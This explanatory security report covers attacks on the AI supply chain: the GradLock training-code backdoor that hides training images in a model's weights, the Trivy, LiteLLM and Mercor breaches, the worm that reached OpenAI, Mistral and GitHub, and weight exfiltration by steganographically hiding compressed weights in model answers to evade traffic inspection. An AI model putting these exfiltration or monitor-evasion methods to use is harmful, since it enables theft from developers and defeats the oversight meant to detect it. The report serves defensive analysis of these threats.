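*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026) presents GradLock, a laboratory attack in which the training software contains the hostile code and the finished model carries the stolen data out. It is designed for places where nobody can copy the training data but a trained model may leave, such as hospitals and research centres with secure data rooms. It also works against developers that publish their weights, since anyone can then download them.

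The tampered component looks like an ordinary helper that sets a model's starting weights, but it also copies some of the training images into the model's final layers. It stores each pixel's brightness as a weight, scaled down to resemble a normal one. During training, a model's weights change a little after each batch of examples, which would normally destroy the images. GradLock blocks changes to the weights that hold them, and the rest of the model learns to work around these fixed values. An attacker who later gets the model knows which weights to read and reverses the scaling to recover the images.

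Kim and colleagues hid 100 images in each of several image classifiers, using handwritten digits, faces and photographs of objects. They recovered the images almost perfectly in less than a second, scoring 1.000 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Methods that try to reconstruct images from an untampered model scored about 0.55 at best for digits and 0.21 for faces. At the default setting, the model had room for about 146 images and lost only about 0.2% of its accuracy.

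The hidden images also survived changes that people commonly make before using a model. Storing the weights at lower precision left the main features intact. Removing 30% of the weights caused some colour loss, and further training added visible noise, but the faces were still recognisable. An older technique, which hides data in the least significant digits of the weights, failed under the same changes.

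The images measured only 64 by 64 pixels, and all the models were image classifiers, so the paper doesn't measure how much text an attacker could hide in a language model. A developer that keeps its weights private is safe from this attack until someone steals them.

A file scanner would find no code in a GradLock model, even though the model contains private data. A statistical check might detect the tampering if the defender had normal models of the same kind for comparison. The researchers compared 30 tampered models with 30 normal ones and concluded that the differences were mostly within the usual variation, but in the models trained on photographs of objects, tampering halved the spread of the weights, from 0.214 to 0.106. They also suggest rearranging the weights before release so that the attacker no longer knows where to look, but did not test this.

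The tampered training code is easier to examine than the finished model, but when Kim and colleagues gave it to 30 final-year software students as part of a course project, only five tried to inspect it and one found the problem, with the help of an AI code review tool. The paper's summary gives the failure rate as 93.3%, but one success in 30 is a failure rate of 96.7%. The students had little experience of machine learning and were using code from their own course, so they had less reason to be suspicious than a professional engineer choosing a package from the internet.

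## Theft through contractors and vendors

The best-documented theft from a contractor that works for AI developers is the breach of Mercor in March 2026. Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and grade training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Fortune). The intruder reached Mercor through two open-source tools that neither Mercor nor its customers controlled.

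### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Developers run it automatically in their build pipelines, which often also hold valuable credentials. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited an incorrect setting in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some, which the attackers kept using.

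On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. Users usually choose a version of an add-on by its tag, a label that anyone who controls the repository can point at different code. The attackers did this to 76 of the add-on's 77 tags, so even pipelines that had used the same version for years ran the attackers' code. That code searched the build machine for credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team discovered the attack after about three hours, but the attackers got back in on 22 March and published two more malicious versions.

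LiteLLM, the gateway whose flaws an earlier section describes, used Trivy to check its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how they think this exposed the project. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, and the pipeline ran a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could also read the key to LiteLLM's PyPI account.

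The attackers used that key to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, so they did not have to change LiteLLM's source code or use its release system. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. The upload happened on 24 March. LiteLLM's incident report, by Dholakia and Jaffer, gives a start time of 10:39 UTC that day, and Mercor also dates the intruder's access to its systems from 24 March. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and a lawsuit it describes against Mercor incorrectly date the upload to 27 March.

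In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in LiteLLM's gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the code also ran in programs that never used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud keys, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Anyone who installed LiteLLM in those 40 minutes without specifying a version could have received the malicious code, as could anyone who installed a package that depends on LiteLLM. Users of the official container image were safe because that image fixes the versions of its packages.

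The code in the Trivy attack contained a comment naming TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals from cloud systems. Aqua Security notes that attackers can plant a false name, but it considers TeamPCP's involvement plausible because the methods match the group's earlier work.

### The break-in at Mercor

In its public accounts, Mercor does not explain how a malicious version got onto its machines. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated 25 June, states that the malware let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. In the letter, Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", but that description fits Trivy. Mercor also says it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", although by its own dates the intruder had access for up to seven days.

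The next step in the attack is less certain. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), an analysis for the SANS Internet Storm Center, states that the intruder reportedly entered with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that joins a company's computers into a private network. Mercor's letter does not mention this. If the report is right, it explains how stolen passwords led to stolen files, because someone with a valid Tailscale credential can connect to the network as if they were an employee working from home.

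Hartman also summarises Wiz's findings about TeamPCP's attacks on other victims. The group used TruffleHog, a free tool that security teams use to find leaked secrets, to check which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours of confirming a key, it was listing the victim's servers, databases and storage. A company that took several days to notice it had installed the bad version would probably have been too late to keep the group out.

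The extortion group Lapsus$ then announced that it had Mercor's data. Nolan reported that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, though security researchers believed TeamPCP had begun working with the group. Lapsus$ published samples and claimed to have about four terabytes in total. Mercor finished its investigation in June, and its public summary, Mercor (2026), describes a much smaller loss.

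| Subject | Mercor's account | Claims by Lapsus$ |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Confirms that the intruder downloaded data, gives no total | About 4 terabytes |
| Experts' personal data | Sensitive information of a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents |
| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes |
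| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets |
| Employees' data | None affected | No separate figure |

The Next Web writes that Mercor "found" a loss of about four terabytes, but attributes the figures to court filings and the hackers. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate because a larger theft puts more pressure on the victim to pay. Mercor has a reason to understate the loss, and its wording is vague enough to cover a serious one. A lawsuit alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, which would be under 1% of five million, so both sides could be describing the same number.

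Neither account establishes that the intruder took a developer's training methods. According to Nolan, reports that the stolen material included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. Mercor says it gave each customer findings about that customer's own data, so the developers probably know more than the public.

### What labelling instructions would tell a rival

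When a developer pays experts to grade a model's answers, it has to tell them what a good answer is. To train a model to draft better contracts, for example, it might instruct lawyers on which mistakes to penalise most and whether to prefer a short answer to a complete one, with graded examples of each. A rival who had these instructions could give them to its own lawyers and get similar training data. The rival would also learn which skills the developer was trying to improve. Developers mostly pay for expert help where their models do badly, so a list of current projects roughly shows where the models are weak.

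Data-selection rules determine which examples go into training. One rule might drop every question the current model already answers correctly, while another might keep only answers on which two experts agree. Someone who reads the rules can skip the experiments used to develop them. The Next Web similarly argues that a training method is harder for competitors to reproduce than a dataset.

However, these documents are less secret than model weights. The experts have to read the instructions to follow them, so a rival could learn some of the instructions by hiring one of the experts. Instructions also go out of date as models improve. A breach at a vendor is worse than a leak by one contractor because the vendor may hold instructions for many projects from several competing developers.

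The claimed four terabytes are a poor measure of how much of this Mercor lost, because video and identity documents make up about three quarters of the total. Those files matter greatly to the people in them but would help a rival developer very little. The instructions for a whole project might fit in a few pages of text, which could be in a Slack message as easily as in a database.

### How many organisations were exposed

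Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The Next Web reports that more than 1,000 business software environments were compromised through Trivy, and that the European Union's computer emergency team traced a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign. These figures count different things, and neither shows how many organisations had data stolen.

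At its average rate of about 97 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 90,000 times in 40 minutes. The number of affected companies must be far smaller, since many downloads were of older, pinned versions, and one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

Few victims came forward at first. Hartman wrote on 1 April that Mercor was the first organisation to confirm a breach from the campaign. The software maker ownCloud had disclosed that the Trivy attack reached its build systems, but said no customer data was compromised. Lapsus$ had released data that it said came from the drug company AstraZeneca, which had neither confirmed nor denied the claim. An organisation whose stolen keys were never used would have had little to report.

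### What Mercor's clients and contractors did

Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely. The Next Web, citing Wired, said in early April that OpenAI was investigating what it might have lost but had not paused its projects with Mercor. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure.

By the end of June, Mercor was reporting that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. In July, a headline in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) said that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. Later that month, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article in Chinese, reported that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor.

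Mercor's business grew despite the breach. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to 茄子's article, which summarises a financial document obtained by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers. On 10 November, Mercor's chief executive announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor did not lose most of its customers over the breach. The other developers may have concluded that they had lost little, or they may have needed Mercor's experts too much to leave.

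People whose personal data Mercor held filed lawsuits. HR Dive found at least four class actions in the federal court for northern California in April, all brought by independent contractors who had worked through Mercor. In the Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven suits by 22 April. The data allegedly lost included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor said in June that it had no evidence of anyone using the data for fraud, and it offered affected experts two years of credit monitoring. The suits concern the workers' privacy and do not seek compensation for any training methods that the developers may have lost.

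### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model built to find and exploit software flaws, on its release. Anthropic had given access only to a few partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group was a third-party contractor for Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and could still reach it when Bloomberg published the story.

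Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity outside the vendor's environment, EM360Tech reported.

Bloomberg reported the link to Mercor, but Anthropic's statement does not mention the company. According to Bloomberg, the group based its guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. Fortune does not identify Mercor as the vendor whose environment the group used.

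None of these reports describes a theft of the model's weights. The group sent requests to a model that stayed on its original servers, and Anthropic could stop this by closing the group's access. If Bloomberg is right about Mercor, though, even a minor detail such as how a company names its systems can help an intruder weeks after the original theft. A developer deciding what its vendors may see probably wouldn't treat such a detail as secret.

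### What a contract can require

A developer can use its contract to limit what the vendor holds. Mercor says the effect on its customers was small because many of them "operate on their own platforms rather than ours". Under that arrangement, the experts log in to the developer's system and read their instructions there, so an intruder at the vendor may find little more than names and payment records. But the developer has to run the platform and give accounts to many people it did not hire, which is a risk because, as the Mythos case shows, one contractor's access can be enough to let others in. Where a vendor needs copies of files, the contract can require separate storage and keys for each customer, so that one stolen credential does not open everyone's data.

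The contract can also give the developer a right to audit the vendor. After the breach, Mercor began auditing all its third-party dependencies, replacing its keys regularly and monitoring its systems around the clock. Its customers could have asked for these measures beforehand. An auditor could also have checked whether Mercor pinned its packages, because pinning would have kept the malicious versions of LiteLLM out of any system that installed it from a fixed list. But an audit covers a company's systems only at the time of the visit, so it would have been unlikely to catch the malicious versions themselves, which were available for only 40 minutes.

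A right to audit Mercor would not have covered LiteLLM or Trivy, where the worst mistakes occurred. Companies download such tools for free, under licences that generally exclude any warranty. Workers in one Texas lawsuit are trying to hold companies further up the supply chain liable as well. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists the defendants as Mercor, Delve Technologies (a firm that helps companies pass security audits) and the company behind LiteLLM.

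Notice of a breach is most useful when it comes early, even if it is incomplete. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April but did not tell them which of their data the intruder had taken until 25 June, 87 days after the intrusion ended. It said the review was slow because it had to be accurate. A developer can't wait that long to cancel a key, so the contract can require a first warning within hours of a suspected breach and a full list of the affected files by a later deadline. TeamPCP's speed suggests that even three days would be too long for the first warning.

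A deletion clause can require the vendor to erase instructions, drafts and recordings when a project ends, which leaves less to steal in a later breach. The clause has to cover backups, chat messages and support tickets as well as the main database, since the Lapsus$ samples appeared to come partly from such places. The developer also needs a way to verify the deletion, because a vendor may certify it in good faith and still have copies it has forgotten.

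None of these clauses binds the thief. A developer can sue its vendor for breaking the contract, but it would have to prove what the lost secret was worth, and many contracts cap the damages. The developer can replace stolen keys and write new test questions, but it cannot make a rival forget which training method worked. Meta's pause kept new material from Mercor but could not recover anything already taken.

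Contracts also have to cover what a vendor learns from serving competitors. Foody writes of Mercor's work for AI developers and for other businesses: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." In November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company was also seeking Chinese AI developers as clients. A developer can forbid a vendor to reuse the developer's instructions for other clients, but it will struggle to detect violations when the same experts and managers move between clients' projects.

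## Theft through developers' computers and code repositories

Attackers can steal proprietary code through an engineer's computer. The computer holds copies of the code the engineer is working on, and any package or editor extension the engineer installs can read both that code and the credentials for downloading more. An extra login step, such as a passcode sent to a phone, protects the repository only when the engineer signs in. The computer then stores a token so that programs can fetch code without another login, and a malicious package can send this token to an attacker.

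In May 2026, a worm (a malicious program that spreads between systems by itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud exploited this at many companies within days. It reached OpenAI and the French model developer Mistral AI, and a week later it led to a larger theft at GitHub, where many companies store their code. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief 26-06* (2026), a monthly summary from the European Union's computer emergency team, attributes the worm to TeamPCP, the group suspected of the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM.

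### How the worm spread

The attack began on 11 May with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Programmers download it more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to the project's investigation, described in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

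The attackers got in through TanStack's build pipeline, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Open-source projects accept proposed changes from strangers, and one of TanStack's jobs handled these proposals with too few restrictions. The attackers used that job to put their own files into a cache, where the pipeline stores files for reuse. When a later job loaded the cache, the attackers' code ran inside the pipeline.

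The pipeline requested a short-lived token for each release instead of storing a permanent publishing password, which is normally safer. But the attackers' code was already running inside the pipeline, so it could take a fresh token and publish with it. npm accepted the resulting releases as genuine, with valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a file was built.

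On each machine that installed one of these releases, the malware searched for GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, pipeline secrets and login keys. If it found a token that could publish another package, it could release an infected version of that package and spread to its users. CERT-EU counted more than 160 compromised packages on npm and PyPI, including packages from Mistral, the automation company UiPath and the OpenSearch project. TeamPCP then published the worm's source code. By 17 May, researchers had found four malicious packages from a different attacker, including a copy of the worm.

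TeamPCP had used the same method in March, when credentials stolen through Trivy gave the group access to LiteLLM. The worm automated part of this work, so the group no longer had to choose each new target by hand.

### What the intruders took from OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub

| | OpenAI | Mistral AI | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First infected | Two employees' computers | One developer's computer | One employee's computer |
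| Source of the infection | TanStack packages | TanStack packages | Nx Console, an editor extension |
| What the intruders reached | Some of the repositories open to the two employees | A code-management system | Internal repositories |
| Loss the company confirmed | Limited credential material, no code | Data outside its core repositories, no amount given | About 3,800 repositories |

OpenAI lost the least. Its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) says that attackers took only credentials from its repositories and that it had not seen anyone misuse them. The repositories also contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company began replacing those certificates. It was already introducing a setting that blocks newly published packages, but the two compromised computers did not have it yet.

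The malware was built to collect credentials, which may explain why it took no code. An intruder with the same access who wanted code could probably have downloaded the repositories. Security researchers at Hacktron AI later reached OpenAI's private repositories by another route. They began on 23 July with a flaw connected to Discourse, a third-party program for running online forums, then took over an employee's ChatGPT account and used it to get into the company's internal GitHub environment. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude, disclosed the flaws to OpenAI and received a $6,500 reward. OpenAI fixed the flaws and revoked the affected tokens.

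The worm published infected versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect their programs to the company's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) lists nine bad versions on npm and one on PyPI. The npm versions were online for just over three hours, according to the advisory's copy at CIRCL, but did no damage because they looked for a file under the wrong name. The PyPI version did work, and collected credentials from Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it. CERT-EU, citing Microsoft, says it also contained a destructive function aimed at machines in Israel and Iran.

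The attackers reached GitHub through Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) reports that one of the extension's developers had been hacked after the TanStack attack. On 18 May the attackers used that developer's access to publish a malicious version, which was available for 18 minutes. The malicious version ran whenever the editor started and disguised its command as routine setup for connecting AI tools. Notebookcheck's *VS Code supply chain attack hits GitHub, OpenAI, and Mistral AI* lists its targets, including password vaults, GitHub and npm tokens, Amazon cloud credentials and the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code. The article's introduction attributes all three breaches to the extension, but OpenAI had disclosed its own breach five days before the malicious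 version appeared.

One GitHub employee installed it. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says the company detected and contained the attack the same day. It describes the attackers' figure of about 3,800 repositories as "directionally consistent" with the company's findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) says the repositories contained proprietary source code and internal configuration data. GitHub also acknowledged that some repositories included excerpts from customers' support conversations.

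GitHub found no evidence that the intruders had reached its customers' repositories. If they had, one employee's infected editor could have exposed the private code of many AI developers. The stolen code may still help someone reach those repositories, because anyone who can read a service's source code can search it for flaws. The Hacker News (2026) cites a researcher who linked the stolen repositories to GitHub Actions, the service that TanStack's attackers had misused. GitHub advised customers who run its software on their own servers to prepare for more frequent security updates in the following months.

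TeamPCP and Lapsus$, the group that had claimed to have Mercor's data, offered to sell the GitHub repositories for $95,000. They wrote that they did not want a ransom from GitHub and would publish everything for free if nobody bought it.

### What became of the Mistral files

A few days after the worm reached Mistral, an account using TeamPCP's name offered to sell about 450 of the company's repositories for $25,000. The seller said they contained five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The account promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to buy the files back, and threatened to publish them all within a week if no buyer came forward.

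The offer was weak evidence of what the group had. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no samples or technical proof in the post, only a list of repository names. Some names, such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "mistral-inference-internal", suggest work on the models themselves. Others, such as "pfizer-rfp-2025" and "kyc-doc-agent", look like work for particular customers or industries. The names seem plausible, but an intruder can sometimes learn a repository's name without being able to open it.

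In its advisory, which closed on 14 May, Mistral said the attack had "no impact" on its global infrastructure and did not mention stolen code. Mistral later confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer, in a statement TechRadar quotes, that the attackers had compromised a code-management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, managed user data, or research and testing environments.

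Mistral and the seller could both be telling the truth. A company may have hundreds of repositories for customer projects, demonstrations and internal tools that it doesn't consider core. Much depends on whether Mistral counts its internal fine-tuning and inference code as core. The confirmed facts are that attackers got into a system holding code and that some data was affected. The claims about how many repositories were taken and what they contain come from the seller.

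On 17 September someone posted a new offer on a criminal forum under the title "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026), published the next day by the French site Numerama, reported that Mistral denied any intrusion. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked much like the material from May. Someone was most likely reselling old files, in which case Mistral could truthfully deny a new breach while its code was still for sale.

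The September seller may not have been the original thief. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two alleged core members of TeamPCP on 26 August, and that the group had earlier given other criminals access to its stolen data in return for a share of any ransom. A promise to sell to a single buyer means little once several groups have had access to the files. Even a buyer who paid in May could have copied and resold the files.

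### Anthropic's accidental publication of Claude Code

Anthropic made Claude Code's proprietary source code public on 31 March 2026. Companies usually compress such programs before publishing them, which removes most of the names and comments that make code readable. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) explains that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that engineers use to trace the compressed code back to the original, and attributes this to one missing line in the build settings.

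No attacker was involved, but the code spread far faster than Mistral's. People made thousands of copies within hours, and programmers soon rewrote the software in Python and Rust. The Decoder reported more than 8,000 copies on GitHub despite mass takedown requests.

The code revealed how Anthropic controls a model over a long task. It contained a system for deciding what to keep as a conversation grows, an unreleased mode in which the program runs in the background, and defences against distillation. Competitors now have a blueprint for the program's design, which The Decoder argues they can use to copy Claude Code's abilities. But much of its ability comes from the model it sends requests to, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, so a competitor that connected the same program to a weaker model could get worse results.

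### What code is worth without the weights

An organisation that already trains large models can learn from stolen training code how to divide the work among thousands of processors, restart after a failure and set the many values that determine how a model learns. Engineers find good values by trial and error, so a rival with a similar cluster could save weeks of expensive experiments. It would still have to adapt the code to its own chips.

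Inference code, which runs a finished model, can make each reply cheaper. A competitor that stole a technique for serving its customers with 10% fewer processors would save the cost of those processors for as long as it used the technique. The gain may be smaller in practice because good public programs such as vLLM already provide much of this efficiency. The stolen code may also not suit a model with a different architecture.

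Mistral is an unusual case because it publishes the weights of many of its models. For those models, the company's unpublished training methods may be worth more to a thief than another copy of the weights. Someone with genuine fine-tuning code could adapt the published models much as Mistral's own engineers do. The archive on offer also listed a repository called "chatbot-security-evaluation". If it contained the company's tests for harmful or manipulated answers, an attacker could see which tricks Mistral had checked for and which it had missed.

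The asking prices were low, at about $56 per repository for Mistral and $25 for GitHub, but they are a poor guide to the victims' losses. Buyers may have doubted that the files were genuine, and a legitimate company that used them would risk a lawsuit. Criminals may also prefer credentials because they can use them immediately, though TeamPCP earned little even from credentials. Mon Guide Finance quotes a Google researcher's estimate that the group made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its attacks, while its victims spent several hundred million dollars on repairs.

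Stolen code also loses value as the victim replaces it. The security company CrowdSec learned in September 2026 that someone had leaked its private repositories in May. CrowdSec (2026) says most of the code had changed significantly since then, and that the leak could do little harm because the company's product depends on a large network of users, which nobody can copy from a repository. CrowdSec has an interest in playing down the damage, but a model developer could make a similar argument about its data, chips and staff.

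A thief can benefit most quickly from stolen code by using it to plan another break-in. Repositories often name internal servers, describe how systems connect, and contain keys that an engineer forgot to remove. The thief can exploit this information without a computing cluster. It remains useful until the developer changes the systems it describes, which can take much longer than replacing a password.

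### Weights in the public accounts of these attacks

None of the three companies confirmed a theft of weights in the May attacks. OpenAI said on 13 May that it had found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised. Mistral said the breach did not reach its research environments, and GitHub described only the theft of internal repositories. The size of the Mistral archive partly supports the company's account. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories averages about 11 megabytes per repository, which is reasonable for code. The archive could hold a small model stored at low precision, but not a leading one.

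Developers seldom keep large weights files in code repositories, which handle huge files badly. They more often keep them in cloud storage or on the training cluster. An intruder who has reached a repository therefore usually needs another credential to reach the weights, and the developer may notice or block the attempt. At Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, attackers in the same campaign used a stolen token to download the company's code and then demanded money. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attackers never got beyond its GitHub environment.

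These accounts cannot rule out thefts elsewhere. TeamPCP's thefts became widely known partly because the group advertised what it had taken. A government or competitor that stole weights for private use would have good reason to keep quiet. CrowdSec's four-month delay also shows that a victim may not notice that criminals have taken its files.

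## Copying model weights out of a data centre

At 10 megabytes a second, an intruder would need a little over eight minutes to copy the five gigabytes of code that a seller advertised after the Mistral breach. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, 200 times as much.

The transfer is also easier to notice because the servers that run a model normally send out very little data. They reread the weights for every few characters they produce, but send only the text to the user, and ten pages of text is about 30 kilobytes. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposes using this low output to guard against theft by capping the total amount of data the servers can send out.

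### How long a copy takes

The transfer time in seconds is:

T = N × b / (8 × c × r)

N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that store each one. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The thief can shrink the file by a compression factor, c, before sending it. The rate, r, is the number of bytes per second that can leave unnoticed, which is usually far less than the cables could carry.

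A model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte without compression (c = 1). Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. These speeds are illustrative, not measurements from any developer's network.

The blog post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, or 11.6 megabytes a second on average. If the network were capped at that rate, a thief sending 10 megabytes a second would displace most of the company's answers, and customers would soon complain. A commenter estimated that a data centre's daily text output and the size of a leading model are both between one and ten terabytes.

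### Compressing the weights before sending them

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) measured how far a thief could raise c. It assumes the attacker has already broken into a server that answers users and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access to the building. The defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the attacker uses steganography, hiding the weights inside normal-looking answers to accounts the attacker controls.

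The compression method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with a reference to the most similar entry in a shared list. It then compresses the remaining errors the same way, for up to four rounds. This damages the model, so after the theft the attacker restores the file to full size and trains the model briefly to repair it.

The researchers tested two small open models, normally stored at about 16 bits per weight, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. They compared their method with AQLM, a leading way to compress models for everyday use.

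| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score, thief's method | MMLU score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5%) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5%) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The paper's main result is that the smaller model's exam score fell by only 1.6 percentage points at 1.15 bits. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The exam score also understates the damage, since the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose by about half on ordinary web text.

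The repair used a billion tokens of training text, roughly 0.01% of what the original developer had used. A model with random weights scored only 25.6% after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the stolen weights.

The larger model lost much more, but the researchers repaired it with only 50 million tokens. The two tests therefore don't show whether large models are easier or harder to compress. Brown and colleagues think large models may be easier, because they could compress Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, with little numerical error. They did not fully evaluate the compressed model, so their work doesn't show whether it could still answer questions.

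### Why a thief can accept more compression

Compression adds computation to every request a company serves. Cloudflare's *Unweight* explains that GPUs cannot calculate with compressed weights, so the server has to decompress them each time it uses them. Cloudflare made a model 22% smaller without losing quality, a factor of only about 1.3. Companies accept some loss of quality to lower their costs, and often serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, but customers would notice a severe loss.

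A thief decompresses the file once and can spend days doing it. The repaired model can be as large as the original, since it no longer has to be sent over the network. The thief also has no customers expecting the original's quality, and may accept a slightly worse model because training an equally good one from scratch would cost far more.

### What compression does to the transfer time

Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model of roughly GPT-4's size, which they took to be 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Their estimates, given below, assume that the attacker controls 200,000 accounts, can use a tenth of the data in each answer, and compresses the weights 32-fold.

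| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Stealing model weights through text alone is slow, even after compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, a larger speedup than compression provides.

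Compressing the weights 32-fold, to half a bit each, goes further than the researchers managed with little loss of quality. The smaller Qwen model had already lost eight percentage points at 0.58 bits. The estimate also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, however much data the attacker sends. With video, the attacker would send 23 terabytes a day. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which might attract attention.

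The gain is smaller if the developer already stores its weights at 8 bits each, as in the example of the one-terabyte model. Reducing them to 1.15 bits each shrinks the file by a factor of seven, to 144 gigabytes. The transfer would then take four hours at 10 megabytes a second, or 40 hours at 1 megabyte a second. A security team that needs a day to investigate an alarm might stop the slower transfer but would be too late to stop the faster one.

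### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit works even against an intruder who controls the servers, if a separate device enforces it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits for the systems that hold its weights, and called this control more experimental than its others. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to copy a model before being detected, and said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. The security standard behind these measures did not cover states that target the company specifically.

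A limit below normal traffic would block answers to customers, which is its main drawback. By the blog post's estimate of one terabyte of text a day, a limit equal to normal traffic would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model by only about a day. Real limits also need spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief can use that capacity when the service is quiet.

Developers can lower the limit on outgoing data by compressing the text first. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a language model to losslessly compress chatbot answers to 18% of their size, and to 9% after tuning the model to the topic. At 9%, a terabyte of daily text becomes 90 gigabytes, and an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take 11 days to steal. A thief who compressed the weights to 144 gigabytes would need 1.6 days.

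The method requires extra computing at both ends, where the model must produce identical outputs. Small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more concisely cut maths answers to between 3% and 4% of their size, but the user then gets the rewritten text instead of the original.

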